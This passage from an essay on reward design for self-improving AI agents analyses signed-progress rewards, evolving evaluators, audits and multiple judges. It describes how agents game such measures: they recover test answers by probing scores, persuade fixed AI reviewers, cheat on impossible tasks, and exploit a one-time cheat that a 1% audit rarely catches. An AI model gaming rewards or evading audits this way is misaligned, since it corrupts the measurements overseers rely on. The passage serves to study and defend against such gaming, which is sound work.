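After 1,000 steps, the agent has earned 500 under the second rule with no net gain in knowledge. Mittal and Gupta ran a cycle of this kind 20 times. The reward that ignored losses averaged 1.42, while the signed reward was −0.07 because the models ended slightly worse. A follower metric has the same weakness if it counts every new follower but doesn't subtract those who leave, since the same people could follow, unfollow and follow again.

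### False credit on a finite test

A real test has a limited number of questions, so its result differs somewhat from what an unlimited test would give. Let Δ be the largest such difference across all the models the agent could become. The first model's score might be too low by Δ and the last model's too high by Δ, so the agent's total reward can exceed its true improvement by at most 2Δ. The scores of the models in between cancel out, so this limit does not depend on the number of steps.

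If the agent can become any one of N models, the test has n randomly chosen questions, and the error on a single question lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

Mittal and Gupta cap the error on a question at about 4.6. With 10,000 questions, 1,000 possible models and δ = 5%, the false credit is at most 0.21. A billion possible models would raise this only to 0.32. But training a large neural network can produce any of far more models than that, including some that have memorised the test, so the formula gives no useful limit.

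Mittal and Gupta verified the core of their argument in Lean, which can check that the sum telescopes but not that a particular laboratory has kept its test sealed.

### How the guarantee fails

In one experiment, Mittal and Gupta scored agents on data from their own training instead of the hidden test. Measured this way, progress was between 29 and 30, but on the hidden test it was only about 0.73, so the training data overstated it roughly 40 times. An agent can produce such a gap by learning one easy subject after another and forgetting each as it moves on. The total includes the gains but not the forgetting, because the intermediate scores cancel only when they all come from the same test.

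In another, they trained a model directly on a test of 24 questions. It appeared to improve by 2.39 on those questions but got worse by 1.50 on fresh ones.

An agent can also learn the answers without seeing the questions. If a test of 200 yes-or-no questions reports a precise score after every attempt, the agent can change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises its score. After about 200 attempts, it has every answer right and has learned nothing about the subject. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that could check its score 8,000 times on a 200-question test. Its false credit averaged 3.24, well above the supposed limit of 1.64, and it beat the limit in all 20 trials. The theorem still holds, but the attacker's models broke its assumption that test results fall within Δ of the truth.

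They tried four defences:

- Scoring each attempt on a fresh random part of a larger set of questions cut the false credit to 1.37.
- Reporting a new score only if it clearly beat the previous best cut it to zero.
- Rounding the scores also cut it to zero.
- So did reporting a single score at the end.

The false credit under the first defence is below the limit but not negligible. The other defences give the attacker less information, but they also give an honest learner less. If the agent sees only one score at the end, the reward can't guide each step of its learning, and that guidance was the reason for choosing this metric over a proof. A longer test partly avoids this trade-off. With 3,200 questions or more, the attacker never beat the limit, even with precise scores.

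### The noisy television

An agent can be made curious by rewarding it for prediction errors, on the theory that surprising things are worth exploring. A well-known weakness of this approach is that an agent that finds a television showing random static may watch it forever, because it can never predict the next picture.

Signed progress rewards a fall in error, and the error on random events can't fall below a certain level. Suppose the agent's model gives a fair coin a 10% chance of heads. Its average error is 1.20, while the best possible model, which gives heads a 50% chance, has an average error of 0.69. The agent can get a reward of 0.51 by learning that the coin is fair, but no further reward from the coin after that.

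Mittal and Gupta tested this with 24 kinds of visual puzzle that an agent could learn and eight that were pure noise. The same program chose what to practise in each run, but the reward differed between runs.

| Reward | Practice spent on noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| Signed progress on the hidden test | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| None, with puzzles drawn at random | 25.0% | 37.6% |
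| None, with noise excluded in advance | 0% | 39.1% |

Signed progress clearly avoids the trap, but it is only about one percentage point better than choosing at random. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that this reward is hard to game than that it greatly improves learning.

Signed progress has an upper limit, unlike a resource count, which can go up forever. An agent that starts with a test error of 3.0 on a subject with a floor of 0.7 can earn at most 2.3 in total. This limit removes the incentive to keep gathering resources once the agent has learned what the test covers. But it also makes the metric unable to guide an open-ended education, which was the main attraction of counting disk space.

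Better prediction also doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right but always claims to be 99% sure. Its average error is 0.93. If it learns to claim 80%, the error falls to 0.50, and the agent is credited with the 0.43 improvement. The model has made real progress in judging its own reliability, but it gives the same answers as before, which doesn't help a laboratory that wanted more correct ones.

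The metric also doesn't measure how the agent behaves. An agent that predicts suppliers' reactions more accurately can negotiate honestly or lie more effectively. It might also lower its test error by training on stolen processors. Mittal and Gupta call their contribution "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee".

### Evaluators that improve

Once an agent has learned everything in a fixed test, the laboratory needs a harder one. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that self-improving systems stalled when every candidate scored about the same on the test. Their system improves its evaluators along with its agents. They took its name from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species evolve against each other rather than towards a fixed standard.

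The obvious danger is that a system free to change its evaluator will choose a more lenient one. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against this with the following procedure:

- It divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents that depend on it.
- Meanwhile, the system breeds new evaluators and tries them on ground truth, a fixed set of held-out examples with known verdicts.
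- At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better than the old one on the ground truth.
- The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never ranks agents by a mixture of two standards.
- In some runs, it also collects what the old evaluator had accepted from the agents, and later evaluators earn credit for rejecting it.

To avoid promoting a lucky evaluator, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy instead of raw scores. Each estimate is the accuracy that an evaluator has a 95% chance of exceeding, given its results so far. An evaluator with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets an estimate of about 0.64, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so the one with the longer record ranks higher.

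The final step treats everything the old evaluator accepted as a mistake, although some of it may have been good. That could encourage evaluators to reject everything. To prevent this, half of an evaluator's score depends on accepting good examples from the ground truth, a quarter on rejecting bad ones, and a quarter on rejecting the collected outputs. An evaluator that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5.

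### Did changing the evaluator help?

The main result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. Iacob and colleagues evolved one coding agent with their system and another with a similar search whose evaluation never changed. The first solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the second solved 21 (75.0%), a difference of only two tasks.

The improved evaluators probably contributed little to this result. Both searches scored coders by running software tests, and the evaluator that changed was an additional AI code reviewer. Every replacement reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed those tests. The last accepted only 21%, but it also rejected most of the changes that passed, and it took over after the winning coder had already appeared.

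The evidence is better for writing scientific papers, where no software test exists. In a version of the system with a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, which made the reviewer useless for telling good papers from bad ones. In the main experiment, four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the writer that evolved with changing reviewers, compared with 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search at a similar cost. The system itself produced one of the four reviewers, but without that reviewer the rates were still 42% and 26%. No human experts read the papers, so this shows only that the writer could persuade several AI reviewers instead of one.

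The same check produces a different result for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The system's best proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built one. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the system's proof writer, that writer scored 4.03 and the hand-built one scored 4.08.

Collecting the old evaluator's acceptances corrected one bias toward AI-written papers. An AI reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After the correction, the new reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and about 30% of the AI-written ones. It agreed with the known verdicts on human-written papers 80% of the time, down from 84% for the system's best earlier reviewer.

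The method depends on the ground truth. For papers, this was a set of past decisions to accept or reject, so an evaluator can learn the mistakes and fashions of the people who made them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that fixed ground truth keeps the evaluators from drifting but also limits them to what it can already measure. They suggest using it as a guardrail and adding richer objectives.

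A laboratory could use the same method for storage by labelling examples of purchased, forged and stolen drives. An evaluator trained on these examples could learn to reject stolen drives, which a count of terabytes can't distinguish from purchased ones. But the evaluator might fail on a trick unlike any of the examples, and someone would have to notice the trick and label it.

### More than one judge

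Any single evaluator has blind spots, and an agent under enough optimisation pressure will tend to find them. Legal systems have a similar problem, since judges make mistakes and witnesses have reasons to lie, and they address it with appeals, higher courts, rules of evidence and records of earlier cases. A laboratory could organise its evaluators in a similar way to make gaming harder than doing the task.

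Letting an agent appeal helps when its task is impossible. If the laboratory has forgotten to supply a file the agent needs, the agent can earn reward only by cheating. It should instead be able to report the problem, attach evidence that someone can check, and state the probability that its appeal will succeed. The laboratory can penalise it by the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This penalty discourages exaggeration. If the agent thinks its chance is 30%, claiming 90% raises its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.57.

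After finishing a task, the agent could also be required to list any shortcuts it took, precisely enough to verify. The reward for an honest list has to be separate from the reward for the task, or the agent might learn to take small shortcuts just to report them. A stronger evaluator, with more computing power and a record of past tricks, would settle any disagreement between the list and the first evaluator's verdict.

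The agent and the first evaluator might both report that nothing was wrong when something was, so the laboratory also needs random audits. If it audits 1% of tasks and an agent uses the same trick in 500 of them, the chance of auditing at least one of those 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Audits therefore work well against repeated cheating, but they offer little protection against an agent that needs to cheat only once, because that task has only a 1% chance of being audited.

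The number of judges matters less than how different they are. If three judges each miss 10% of tricks independently, only one trick in 1,000 gets past all of them, but three copies of the same model share the same blind spots and would still miss one in ten. Someone also has to check the final judge, and people can examine only a small fraction of cases.

### Five conditions

The metrics that have held up have several things in common. Someone other than the agent controls the measurement, so the agent can't simply record a better number. They count something hard to fake, such as valid proofs rather than social media followers. They subtract losses, so the agent can't get credit twice by losing a gain and regaining it. Large measurement errors are either ruled out by a strict limit or about as rare as in a normal distribution, so choosing the best of many attempts doesn't mainly select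 for error. The total also matches the goal.

The first four conditions concern measurement, and better engineering can often help a metric meet them. Proofs of space, for example, make it much harder to keep up a false claim of storage. The last condition depends on what people want. Go meets it because the rules define the goal, and a mathematical proof meets it when the formal statement matches the question and people wanted only an answer.

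The table applies the conditions to each metric as people usually set it up. Disk space refers to the setup in the laboratory's original script, and the bank balance is used as a measure of trading skill.

| Metric | Agent can't write the reading | Total is hard to counterfeit | Losses are charged | Errors aren't heavy-tailed | Total matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk space | No | Partly: drives can misreport their size | Yes | No: a forger can enter any number | No: stolen space counts |
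| Followers | Yes, if the platform is secure | No | Yes | No: fakes come in bulk | Rarely |
| Bank balance | Yes, if the bank is secure | Yes | Mostly: unpaid debts may not show | No: luck can be enormous | Partly: fraud and luck count too |
| Go win | Yes, if the referee runs elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes: each game counts once | Yes, if the code matches the rules |
| Checked proof | Yes, if the checker runs elsewhere | Yes | Not needed: a proof stays valid | Yes: it passes or fails | Only if the statement is right and an answer is enough |
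| Sealed-audit progress | Yes, while the test stays sealed | Yes, if scores reveal little | Yes | Yes: at most 2Δ in total | Only if the goal is prediction |
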